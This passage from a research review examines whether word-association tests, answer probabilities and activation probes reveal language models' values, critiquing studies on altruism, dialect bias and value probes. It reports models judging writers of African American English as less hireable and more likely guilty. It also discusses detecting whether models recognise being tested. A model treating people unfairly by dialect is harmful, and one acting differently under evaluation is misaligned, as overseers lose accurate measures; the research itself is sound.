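
A stronger test would measure associations and decisions separately in many models. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, did this for altruism with 24 models from nine companies.

Each model sorted positive words, such as "generous" and "caring", and negative words, such as "greedy" and "cruel", under "self-interest" or "other-interest". The score was again between −1 and 1:

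altruism bias = share of positive words under other-interest + share of negative words under self-interest − 1

The models then gave advice on 17 dilemmas, three times each. One was whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all, and another was whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move. The models had to answer A or B because they had always chosen the balanced option in an earlier version that included one.

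The average association score was 0.87, and 42 per cent of the models scored above 0.9. The models chose the altruistic option 65.6 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 48 to 85 per cent. Across models, the two measures correlated at 0.22 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.19 to 0.57). Andric concludes that the associations do not predict behaviour.

The data do not support such a firm conclusion. The interval includes zero, the 0.35 that Bai and colleagues found, and the average of 0.10 in people, and 24 models are far too few to detect a correlation as small as 0.10. An earlier pilot found a correlation of −0.63, meaning that models with stronger altruistic associations tended to behave more selfishly. But the pilot had only eight models, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.92 to 0.13. The two results are compatible, and both are too imprecise to establish the true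 correlation.

The high association scores also weaken any correlation with behaviour, because the test can't separate the more altruistic models from the rest if nearly all of them score close to the maximum. If the scores would have been twice as spread out on a harder test, the standard correction for a restricted range would raise the correlation from 0.22 to about 0.41. This calculation shows how easily the test could have missed a link, though it doesn't establish that one exists, because nobody knows how spread out the scores would have been.

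The measure of behaviour is also rough. It uses only 17 dilemmas, so each accounts for about six percentage points of a model's score. The standard deviation between models was 8.8 points, or about one and a half dilemmas, so a slightly different set of dilemmas could have changed the models' ranking considerably.

Choosing the altruistic option may not always reflect altruism. One dilemma asked whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and a model might advise waiting because a rescue attempt could lead to a second death. Andric framed the dilemmas as advice to a friend to discourage evasive answers, and notes that the models were therefore recommending altruism to others, not making sacrifices themselves. A person can be generous with their own money and still think it wrong to tell a friend to give everything away.

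### Values or vocabulary?

Even a perfect association score on Andric's test would be little evidence of a model's values. "Altruistic" and "selfless" describe concern for others by definition, and "selfish" and "self-serving" describe concern for oneself, so a completely selfish person who spoke good English would sort nearly all the words in the way that earns a high score. Andric accepts that the scores reflect semantic associations (links between the meanings of words), not unconscious attitudes.

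A more informative test would use words whose definitions have nothing to do with helping people, such as "sunshine" and "disease". The race IAT similarly uses words whose definitions have nothing to do with race, such as "joy" and "awful". If a model consistently put "sunshine" under "other-interest", the word's definition alone couldn't explain why.

The words in Bai and colleagues' gender tests are better here, since nothing in the definition of "physics" connects it with boys. But the model may still be repeating a stereotype it learned from text, just as critics argued that people's results might reflect stereotypes in their culture. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT did the word test and, when asked whether it could be wrong, immediately pointed out the bias in its associations. It may have treated the original prompt as a request for common stereotypes, much as a person might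 if asked to match "beret" with a nationality.

When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 check its own answers for harmful content, it flagged only about 3 per cent of those on the main race test. But the check covered content such as hate, harassment and violence, and a word list can be biased without containing any of these.

*RPAM* (2026) reports a new word-association measure that reproduced, in three language models, every human association tested. Its scores also correlated at 0.67 to 0.71 with people's ratings of how pleasant individual words are. These results suggest that the measure captures the associations that words have for people, but a model can represent a word as unpleasant to people without treating anyone badly because of it.

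### What is lost without response times?

In the human IAT, every trial has a correct answer, and a delay suggests that a competing association is interfering with the response. The LLM Word Association Test only records which pairing the model chooses, with no correct answer or delay to measure, so the score cannot show whether the model had to overcome a competing association.

Without response times, the score also may not reflect how strong an association is. Suppose one model gives the stereotypical name for each word a probability of 55 per cent, and another gives it 99 per cent. If both always choose the more likely name, both score 1. If they choose at random according to these probabilities, the first will average 0.10 and the second 0.98.

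A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At a temperature of 0, a model nearly always picks the most likely token, while at 1 it picks according to the probabilities it assigns. Andric used 0.1, which could have pushed scores toward the maximum. Bai and colleagues mostly used 1, but in a smaller test at 0, the estimated effect of GPT-4's association scores on its decisions more than doubled. A score of 0.998 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 has stronger associations than people do, and Bai and colleagues warn against comparing model and human scores directly.

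For models, then, "implicit" describes how researchers ask the question. Oldenhof and colleagues make this point in their study of attitudes to Straattaal, a Dutch street language that mixes in words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and English. They gave people an IAT and models the word test, and gave both the same direct rating task. People and most models linked Straattaal with people from a migrant background on both kinds of measure. The similar results do not show that similar processes produced them, because the word test does not separate automatic responses from deliberate ones.

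Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, restore part of the original design by measuring errors instead of time. On each trial, the model sees a word and two pairs of categories, and must choose the pair that contains the word's category. For "salary", the correct choice is whichever pair includes "career". In some trials the pairs match the stereotype ("male + career" and "female + family"), and in others they go against it ("female + career" and "male + family"). If a model makes more mistakes when the pairs go against the stereotype, an association is probably interfering with the task.

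Cohen and Kincaid first estimate how often a model gives a usable answer, then compare its accuracy on those answers alone, so that refusals do not look like bias. They gave each of three models 320 trials, half about gender and careers and half about gender and science. All three nearly always gave a usable answer.

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on careers was 8.6 percentage points lower when the pairs went against the stereotype, or about seven more mistakes in 80 trials. On science, the difference was 2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a difference of 1.7 points on careers and almost none on science, and GPT-5 showed no clear interference on either.

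This is closer to what the IAT measures, because the model's task is to follow a rule unrelated to its opinions. But a model that makes hardly any mistakes will show no interference, whatever its associations. Many people also get nearly every IAT trial right, and their biases appear only in their response times. Cohen and Kincaid accept that a score near zero does not prove that a model is neutral, and they did not test whether interference predicts decisions.

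The models may have differed partly because they ran on their default settings, under which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they answer and Claude Sonnet 4 does not.

### Reasoning can lower the score

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before giving its final answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the LLM Word Association Test with and without reasoning, on 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in Bai and colleagues' study. These were the average scores:

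| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the clearest. The score fell by 69 per cent, and reasoning was the only thing that changed. The two OpenAI scores come from different models, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no reasoning setting, so Apsel and Jones told it to think step by step.

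The researchers then tested words unrelated to social groups. People rate "cause" and "restore" as neutral, but "cause" often appears near words such as "damage", and "restore" near words such as "peace". When asked directly, the models also rated such words about equally, but they tended to pair words like "restore" with positive words and words like "cause" with negative ones. Reasoning did not significantly change these scores in any of the models.

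If reasoning weakened associations in general, both kinds of score should have fallen. Apsel and Jones think reasoning may instead help some models apply the values that developers emphasised in training. The results for individual stereotypes fit this explanation. Reasoning most affected the link between race and guilt, a widely recognised stereotype, and hardly affected the link between skin tone and pleasantness, where "dark" and "light" have many innocent meanings. Direct instructions can have a similar effect. When Bai and colleagues told GPT-4 to treat people from different groups equally, its average score fell from 0.40 to 0.24.

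A lower score could mean that the model will make fairer decisions, or only that it recognises the test. Apsel and Jones did not measure decisions, and they say a reasoning model might still be biased in ways the test misses. Researchers could investigate this by turning reasoning on and off in the same model and checking whether its hiring recommendations change along with its association scores.

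The result of a word-association test can depend on how the researcher connects to the model. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* describes an experiment in which GPT, Gemini and Claude sorted positive and negative words between their own names and a competitor's. All three tended to link themselves with words such as "peace" and "love", and the competitor with "war" and "hate". The preference disappeared when Banaji's team used the interface for programmers instead of the public website. An employer who screens applicants through that interface would therefore learn little from a test run on the website.

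## Do the probabilities a model gives to answers reveal its values?

A model's answer probabilities show how it is likely to respond to one exact prompt, but they are a poor guide to more lasting traits, such as values. They can change when a researcher reorders the options, and they only weakly predict which actions a model will favour. Researchers use them because they show how close a choice was, which a single answer does not show.

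The questions usually come from surveys written for people. A common source is the World Values Survey, in which researchers have asked people in many countries about subjects such as family, religion and politics since 1981. Survey questions are openly about values, unlike the tasks in a word-association test. The method is indirect only in that the researcher looks at the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers.

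### Three ways to score one question

Suppose a question asks whether family is (A) very important or (B) not important. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compare three ways to score a model's response. The usual one, which *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) calls the de facto standard, takes the probability that the next token is each option's letter:

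share for A = probability of "A" ÷ total probability of all the option letters

The division is necessary because some of the probability falls on other tokens, such as "I" or "Certainly".

The second method scores the whole answer, such as "A. Very important", by its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. For an answer of n tokens:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (product of the tokens' probabilities)^(1/n)

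share for A = (1 ÷ perplexity of A) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ perplexity over all the options)

The third method is to ask the question many times and count the replies:

share for A = number of replies that choose A ÷ total number of replies

Shen and colleagues divide any reply without a valid choice equally among the options. On a question with four options, if a model chose A four times out of ten and refused six times, A would get 55 per cent and the others 15 per cent each, so the refusals would look like a divided opinion.

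The three methods can disagree even about a simple case. Suppose a model gives A 90 per cent and B 10 per cent, always starts with the letter, and then almost certainly completes an answer of four tokens:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter | 90% | 10% |
| Perplexity of the whole answer | 63% | 37% |
| Replies sampled at a temperature of 0.7, on average | 96% | 4% |

Perplexity makes the preference look weaker because it averages the one uncertain token with three predictable ones. It can also reverse a close result. If A had 60 per cent and B had 40 per cent, but B's answer was eight tokens long and A's was four, perplexity would slightly favour B.

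Sampling at a low temperature makes the preference look stronger. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At 0.7, B's 0.10 becomes 0.037 and A's 0.90 becomes 0.860, so B's share is 0.037 ÷ 0.897, or about 4 per cent. Five replies would then all miss B about 81 per cent of the time, and a researcher would conclude that the model always chooses A. Shen and colleagues give this example because earlier researchers had sampled five replies at 0.7. Even at a temperature of 1, five replies would all miss B 59 per cent of the time.

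### Option order, labels and a stray space

Shen and colleagues put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to ten open models, and to versions of some of them that had only learned to continue text. They then made changes that should not affect anyone's values:

- **Prompt style:** They used a plain question, a version that started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and a version that first showed a solved example about which animal lives in water.
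- **Order:** They reversed the letters, so that "Very important" went with D instead of A.
- **Labels:** They replaced the letters with other symbols, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3.

They recorded how often the top answer changed and how far the probabilities moved. The second measure matters because the probabilities can shift from 90–10 to 60–40 without changing the top answer.

All three scoring methods were sensitive to these changes. Averaging over the prompt styles did not remove the effects of order and labels. Larger models were less sensitive, but Shen and colleagues still recommend testing them with several prompts. Models that were sensitive to prompt style also tended to be sensitive to order and labels, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.93 for changes in the top answer.

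Perplexity was the most stable method, but part of that advantage may be arithmetical. A method that gives the options similar probabilities will look stable because those probabilities have less room to move. Shen and colleagues make a related point, that a method that gave every option the same score would be perfectly stable but useless. In the tests of prompt style, perplexity had smaller shifts in probability for every model, but clearly fewer changes in the top answer for only three.

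The most striking problem came from how language models divide text into tokens. They treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and some models put most of the probability on the version with the space. Measuring the probability of one version instead of the other could change the top answer on more than half the questions. This is a measurement error, since the model's replies stay the same. Shen and colleagues avoided it by considering both versions. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) similarly adds up the probabilities of the common forms of a word, with and without a space or a capital letter.

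Changes in wording are harder to deal with. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, asked PaLM, a Google model from 2022, how important religion was and then how unimportant it was, and the answers differed. Johnson's benchmark averages over paraphrases and corrects for a model's tendency to favour certain answer words. Averaging reduces the influence of any one phrasing but doesn't remove a bias that all the paraphrases share.

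### Do the scores predict which actions a model favours?

Shen and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write ten everyday situations for each survey question, each with two actions that reflected opposite values. In one situation for the question about family, a person's spouse wants to move their elderly parents into the home, and the person either starts preparing a room or suggests a nearby assisted living facility. A model rated how much it favoured each action, and the researchers compared these ratings with its answers to the survey question.

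The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so the survey scores usually explained between 1 and 9 per cent of the variance in the ratings. Some smaller models showed no significant correlation, or a negative one. The highest correlations, around 0.4, came from sampled replies in two mid-sized Qwen models. Reading the probabilities therefore gave no consistent advantage over counting what the models wrote.

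These figures are close to the average correlations between the IAT and behaviour, and may have some of the same explanations. Averaging the survey scores over many prompt variations should have removed much of the noise, but the situations may match the survey questions poorly. Someone who cares about family might still choose assisted living for parents who need nursing. GPT-4 checked that the actions were relevant, and the researchers did not examine every one themselves.

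The ratings are also opinions about a fictional person's actions, with no consequences for the model. The study therefore shows that a model's answers to one kind of question only weakly predict its answers to another. It does not show how well either would predict what a model does when carrying out a task.

### When probabilities match replies

*My Answer is C* (2024) reported that the probabilities of the first token did not match the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found close agreement in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. They asked a small open model, OLMo-7B, each opinion question 100 times and compared its replies with the log-probabilities. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one set of answers into the other. The average distance was 0.034, compared with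 about 0.25 between random answers and those of real survey respondents.

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) also found that probabilities and written answers gave equivalent results when models had to pick the moral of a fable. Those questions have correct answers, though, so a capable model may be less easily swayed on them than on questions about values.

Both findings can be true because the match between letter probabilities and sampled answers depends on how the reply begins. If a model always starts with the letter of its answer, the letter probabilities are the long-run frequencies of its answers at a temperature of 1. But *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) warns that the first token may instead begin a preliminary comment.

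Suppose a model's reply has a 4 per cent chance of opening with the answer "A", a 1 per cent chance of opening with "B", and a 95 per cent chance of opening with something else, such as "As an AI". The letter method ignores those other openings and reports 80 per cent for A, which describes only the 5 per cent of replies that answer immediately. If 70 per cent of the other replies go on to choose B, the model will choose B about two-thirds of the time overall.

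A close match between a model's answer probabilities and its replies is also weak evidence about its values. It shows that the probabilities predict replies to the same prompt, but reordering the options might change both together, much as people's IAT scores change between sessions. In *MORABLES*, even the best models contradicted about 20 per cent of their own judgements when the researchers reframed the choice, for example as a true-or-false question.

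### One reply, many replies or reasoning first

Researchers who count replies must decide how to generate them. One option is greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives the same reply every time. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies of models' values, ten of which relied on greedy decoding or a single sampled reply.

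Libovický gave 143 prompts based on the World Values Survey to four small open models and compared their average answers with those of people in several countries. The measure was the squared difference between the averages, with each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Between the United States and the United Kingdom the difference was 0.009, and between Germany and Iran it was 0.069. These are the results for the model Mistral compared with Americans:

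| How Mistral answered | Greedy decoding | Sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasoning, then number | 0.188 | 0.022 |

When the model reasoned before answering, its sampled answers were about as close to Americans' answers as those of people in another Western country. With greedy decoding, its answers were much further from Americans' than Germans' answers are from Iranians'.

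Part of this gap follows from comparing averages. If 60 per cent of people support a policy and a model supports it in 60 per cent of its sampled replies, the averages match. With greedy decoding, the model would support the policy every time, and the squared difference would be 0.16. Sampling is therefore a fairer way to compare a model with a population, although the greedy answer may be closer to what some users get.

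A model can match people's average answers without having a similar set of values. Among people, some opinions are correlated, such as views on religion and on whether mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how far the correlations in a model's answers were from those in a population's. Between countries, this distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. For Mistral, it was 1.62, under the settings that brought its average answers closest to Americans'. The model's answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's were. But the models answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so some of the correlation may come from their staying consistent with earlier answers.

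Reasoning can also shift answers in a particular direction. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that it consistently moved models toward self-enhancement (values such as power and achievement) and conservation (values such as security and tradition). Reasoning does not always make answers stable, either. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a Mistral model was notably inconsistent on survey questions at medium and high reasoning effort. A values score therefore applies to a model with particular settings, and researchers need to test the model with the settings its users will have.

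### The dialect study and later evidence

The best-known attempt to find hidden attitudes in probabilities is a study of dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the matched guise technique, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English. A typical prompt was "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and the researchers read the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent":

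score = average of (log-probability after African American English − log-probability after standard English)

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3 per cent after a tweet in African American English and 0.2 per cent after its translation, the score is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities, or 0.41. A positive score means that the adjective is more probable after the African American English version.

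The adjectives that the models linked most strongly to African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded since the 1930s. Yet when the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives. The models also favoured conviction in 69 per cent of hypothetical trials when the defendant used African American English, compared with 62 per cent when the defendant used standard English. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that training with human feedback had hidden the models' racism without removing it.

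Later work has confirmed the bias against the dialect without using probabilities. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and models from the Claude and Gemini families, yes-or-no questions about pairs of texts with the same content, one of them in African American English. All 19 models were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by an average of 31 percentage points. The gap was 77 points when the question was whether the text sounded professional. Some of that larger gap may reflect a view about formal writing, but hireability is a judgement about the person. The main weakness is that these results come from only 15 pairs of texts.

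When Törnberg varied names and kept the dialect constant, all 19 models slightly favoured hiring people with Black names, possibly because developers have trained models to avoid the discrimination that auditors most often look for. If so, the "covert" bias is a response to a cue that the training missed, and asking models about people who write in the dialect is enough to reveal it.

The contrast between kind words about a named group and harsh judgements of its dialect has held up less well. *Aligning to What?* (2025) repeated the method with other models, and all of them were also unfavourable when the prompt named African Americans. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found more bias when the dialect was labelled than when the model had to recognise it, and *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of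 German Dialects* found the same for German. These two results do not directly contradict the 2024 study, because naming a dialect is different from naming a race, but they show that an explicit label often fails to make a model more careful. Kondapally and colleagues also found more bias when a model compared two tweets side by side, as it might compare job applicants when ranking them.

It is also unclear what the probabilities measure. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, applied the method to ten open models, using 260 sentences in four varieties of English and adjectives relevant to housing. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both raised the probability of negative adjectives. But when the researchers compared "the person who likes red" with "the person who likes blue", the differences were only modestly smaller than those between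 varieties of English.

Nigerian Pidgin also increased the scores of opposite adjectives, such as "loud" (0.35) and "quiet" (0.33) for a possible roommate. For a possible neighbour, it raised the scores of negative adjectives by 0.086 on average and positive ones by 0.063, so most of the apparent penalty was a general rise in adjective scores. The results for African American English look more like prejudice, since the scores of negative adjectives rose by 0.215 and those of positive ones fell by 0.097.

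Unfamiliar text may explain some of the scores. Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of 0.92 between how unexpected a variety was to the models and how negative its score was. Their published averages give that figure from only four points, one for each variety, so it is weak evidence. It still raises the same doubt as the first race IAT, in which White students may have been responding to the unfamiliarity of the names. Hofmann and colleagues had tested this explanation with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately account for their results.

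The dialect studies therefore support a conclusion about how models judge certain texts, and Törnberg's plain answers are better evidence for it than small differences in log-probability. The studies do not establish that a model has an attitude that does not show in its answers.

### What remains for models that reason

Companies often restrict access to the probabilities. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* used OpenAI's interface, which returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, and Hofmann and colleagues had to modify their method for GPT-4. Complete probabilities are available mainly for open models.

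Full access would not solve the problem for a model that reasons before it answers. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to A 70 per cent of the time and to B 30 per cent of the time. By the time the model answers, the probability of "A" will be near 100 per cent or near zero, depending on where its reasoning led. That probability measures how firmly the answer follows from the reasoning. To estimate the 70–30 split, researchers would have to sample many complete replies. The margin of error would be about 9 percentage points with 100 replies, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 8,000.

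Researchers often collect far fewer responses per question. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions, using 13 combinations of language and country and four kinds of prompt. It collected 21,008 responses, or one from each model to each question in each condition. This can be enough for averages over many questions, but it cannot show how much a model's answers would vary if the same question were repeated in the same condition.

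In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) instead asked models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to assign a percentage to each option. They chose this method partly because it works without access to the models' probabilities and partly because earlier research had found that it performed better. But these percentages are self-reports. A model that writes "31%" may be estimating how people would answer, which is useful for predicting a survey but much less useful for finding out what the model itself tends to choose.

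Answer probabilities are still useful for comparing versions of an open model that answers briefly and without reasoning. If further training raises the probability of an answer from 55 to 60 per cent, a researcher can see the change directly in the probabilities, but would usually miss it in a sample of 100 replies from each version. The researcher would also have to check that the change remains when the options are reordered, and that it appears in the model's decisions.

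## What does it show when a probe detects a value inside a model?

When a probe detects a value, the model's internal activity differs between texts that involve the value and texts that do not. This is weak evidence about the model's own values, because a model has to recognise patriotism to summarise a patriotic speech, whether or not patriotism affects its own decisions. Probes trained on the model's own choices provide better evidence, as do experiments in which changing the activity also changes what the model does.

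Probes appeal to researchers because they don't depend on what the model answers. But they have a similar problem to answer probabilities, since their results can depend on the texts and prompts that researchers use to build them.

### Building a value probe

A linear probe takes a model's internal activity for a token at one layer, often several thousand numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

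score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are those numbers, the w's are weights that the researcher fits to labelled texts, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction, and the score rises as the activity moves in that direction. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, built probes for ten values, including patriotism, equality, curiosity and rest, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They took these steps for each value:

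1. GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about the value and 400 unrelated to it.
2. A language model explained each sentence in up to 80 words.
3. GPT-4o scored every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind.
4. The researchers ran the explanations through the model they were studying and recorded its activity at every layer.
5. They fitted a probe at each layer to predict the word scores, using 90 per cent of the explanations, and tested it on the rest.

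They kept the layer where the predictions correlated best with GPT-4o's scores, which was usually near the middle of the model.

Each probe gave higher scores to texts about its own value than to texts about the other nine. This was also true of stories that never name the value, such as a story about curiosity in which children find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it. Ratings of the stories by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed well with the probes' scores. The probes had therefore learned to detect more than the value's name, even though every training sentence about a value had to contain it.

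But the labels record how strongly a word brings patriotism to mind, not whether anyone approves of it. These probes therefore detect a topic, and an essay attacking patriotism could score as high as one praising it.

Other researchers start from texts that people have labelled. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) combined three datasets with labels for ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security and self-direction. It measured its probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random text with the value higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. The probes scored 0.82 to 0.84, which the researchers consider reasonable because people often disagree about which values a text expresses.

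The percentage of correct answers is harder to interpret. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, one probe was right 96.7 per cent of the time, but always giving the more common answer would have been right 90 per cent of the time. Another probe was right only 93.3 per cent of the time but was much more informative, because that strategy would have been right only 53.3 per cent of the time.

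### Could the probe have learned arbitrary labels?

A probe with thousands of weights can learn meaningless labels. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. The researcher replaces the real labels with random ones, trains the probe again and compares the two results. Hewitt and Liang called the difference selectivity. If a probe scores 90 per cent with real labels and 85 per cent with random ones, most of its success comes from its flexibility. If it scores only 52 per cent with random labels, the real labels must match something in the model's activity.

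A control task for the probes in *BACH-V* could give every word an arbitrary score, so that "nation" always got 1 and "breeze" always got 5. The same words appear in the training and test texts, so a probe might do well on this task by recognising individual words. Zhang and colleagues did not include such a task in their main experiments. Their comparison between values is a partial substitute, because a probe that had memorised arbitrary words would not be expected to give higher scores to stories about its own value than to stories about other values.

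A control task also can't show that a probe has found the value rather than something that usually accompanies it. Texts about patriotism tend to mention countries. A probe that detected only mentions of countries would do well with the real labels and badly with random ones, so it would pass.

### Described, represented or acted on

Researchers can draw three different conclusions from a successful probe, and each needs its own evidence:

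| Conclusion | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The text describes the value | The probe recovers the label on new texts |
| The model represents the value | The score follows the value when the wording and related topics change |
| The model acts on the value | Changing the activity changes the model's decisions |

A classifier given only the words of a text can often identify what the text is about. If it does as well as the probe, the probe has added little to what the researcher could learn without examining the model's internals. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) notes that earlier surveys of the field also treat decodability (how accurately a probe recovers an attribute), selectivity and influence on behaviour as separate properties.

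A model can also represent values that it does not act on. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise the positions of political parties. They used the probes to find the parts of seven models that promote each party's name, then measured how strongly descriptions of voters activated those parts. The resulting forecasts for six national elections were often closer to real survey data than forecasts from the models' answer probabilities. The models must have held information about the supporters of rival parties, but this does not mean that a model supports all of those parties.

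### Equally accurate probes can measure different things

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why accuracy cannot settle what a probe measures. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a restaurant review praises the service. Score A depends only on the service, while score B adds half a point if the food was good:

| Service | Food | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.5 |
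| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if the writer changes their mind about the food, only score B changes. The same is true for any bonus smaller than one point. Klein calls food a nuisance attribute here, meaning it should not affect the score but often goes along with the target.

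To see how much this matters in practice, Klein trained 70 linear probes in each of four settings on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes differed in which layer they read and how Klein fitted them. In the main experiment, the nuisance matched the target in 90 per cent of the training texts, so most reviews praising the service also praised the food.

Klein then edited test texts to change only the nuisance. Two language models checked the edits, and Klein kept those that both accepted. A shift of 1 means that the edit moved the score by the whole gap between the two classes, for example from a typical score for bad service to a typical score for good service. These are the shifts among probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one:

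| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service in restaurant reviews | Food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse in biographies | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product reviews | Words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product reviews | Words such as "I" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

On Qwen, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score at least halfway to the other class. Replacing neutral words with synonyms typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. More accurate probes were not reliably better at ignoring the attribute they were meant to ignore, and in some settings they were worse. Editing what a review said about the service would not have exposed the problem either, because all of the most accurate probes responded fully to those edits.

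The size of the restaurant result is uncertain. It comes from only 86 pairs of reviews, because the two judges together rejected most of the 210 edits. The shifts were larger when Klein included all 210, so the strict selection did not create the effect.

Klein traces most of it to the training data. In ordinary product reviews, people use "I" about as often in good reviews as in bad ones. But after training on data that linked "I" with bad reviews, adding or removing the word typically changed the score by 0.12 to 0.17. Words such as "not" really are more common in bad reviews, but adding or removing them changed the score by only 0.05 to 0.06.

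When the nuisance matched the target only half the time in training, the average shift mostly disappeared. It was between −0.08 and 0.08 in three of the settings, and between 0.02 and 0.28 for restaurant reviews on Qwen. Individual restaurant reviews still moved by about 0.25, some up and some down.

Researchers can also choose better probes by testing them on texts where the target and nuisance conflict, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. For restaurant reviews on Qwen, this reduced the chosen probe's average shift from 0.69 to 0.54. The shift fell to 0.34 when Klein added probes with the nuisance partly removed. AUROC dropped by about 0.01 each time.

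Klein tested sentiment and occupation, not values, and only in two fairly small models. But the argument about accuracy is mathematical, so it also applies to values. Stories about courage usually involve danger, while stories about equality or rest rarely do, so the comparison between values in *BACH-V* would not reveal whether a "courage" probe was responding to danger. Researchers could check by testing the probe on stories that involve danger but not courage, and on stories that involve courage but not danger. Without that check, a high score for courage is weak evidence of discriminant validity.

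### The direction depends on the prompt

Many researchers skip the fitting step. Instead, they run two sets of prompts through a model, average the activity for each set and use the difference between the averages as the direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined earlier uses of this method to measure whether models can tell a test from ordinary use.

Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, paired them in all 36 combinations, and used the same tasks with every pair. Two directions built from the same pair but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had an average similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

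The choice of prompts also determined whether larger models scored higher. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had disagreed on this question, and Noël's prompts produced both answers.

Differences between the models themselves accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. Adding more test questions would hardly help, because the models' ranking changes from prompt to prompt. Noël estimates that a fair comparison would need about nine prompt pairs even on generous assumptions, and most studies use one. The exact figures are rough because they come from only four models, but the general pattern also appeared in two other model families.

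Noël also adapted the control task to this method by randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as the test. The resulting directions should carry no information about testing, yet their scores were 70 to 116 per cent of those in one of the earlier studies. This may be partly because the texts for the two conditions looked so different. A classifier that only counted words separated them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993.

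None of this shows that models can't recognise a test, and Noël did not study values. But researchers build directions for truthfulness and refusal in the same way, and a direction for "respects tradition" would also depend on the wording someone chose. One pair of prompts is not enough to conclude that one model respects tradition more than another.

### Probes for ethical frameworks

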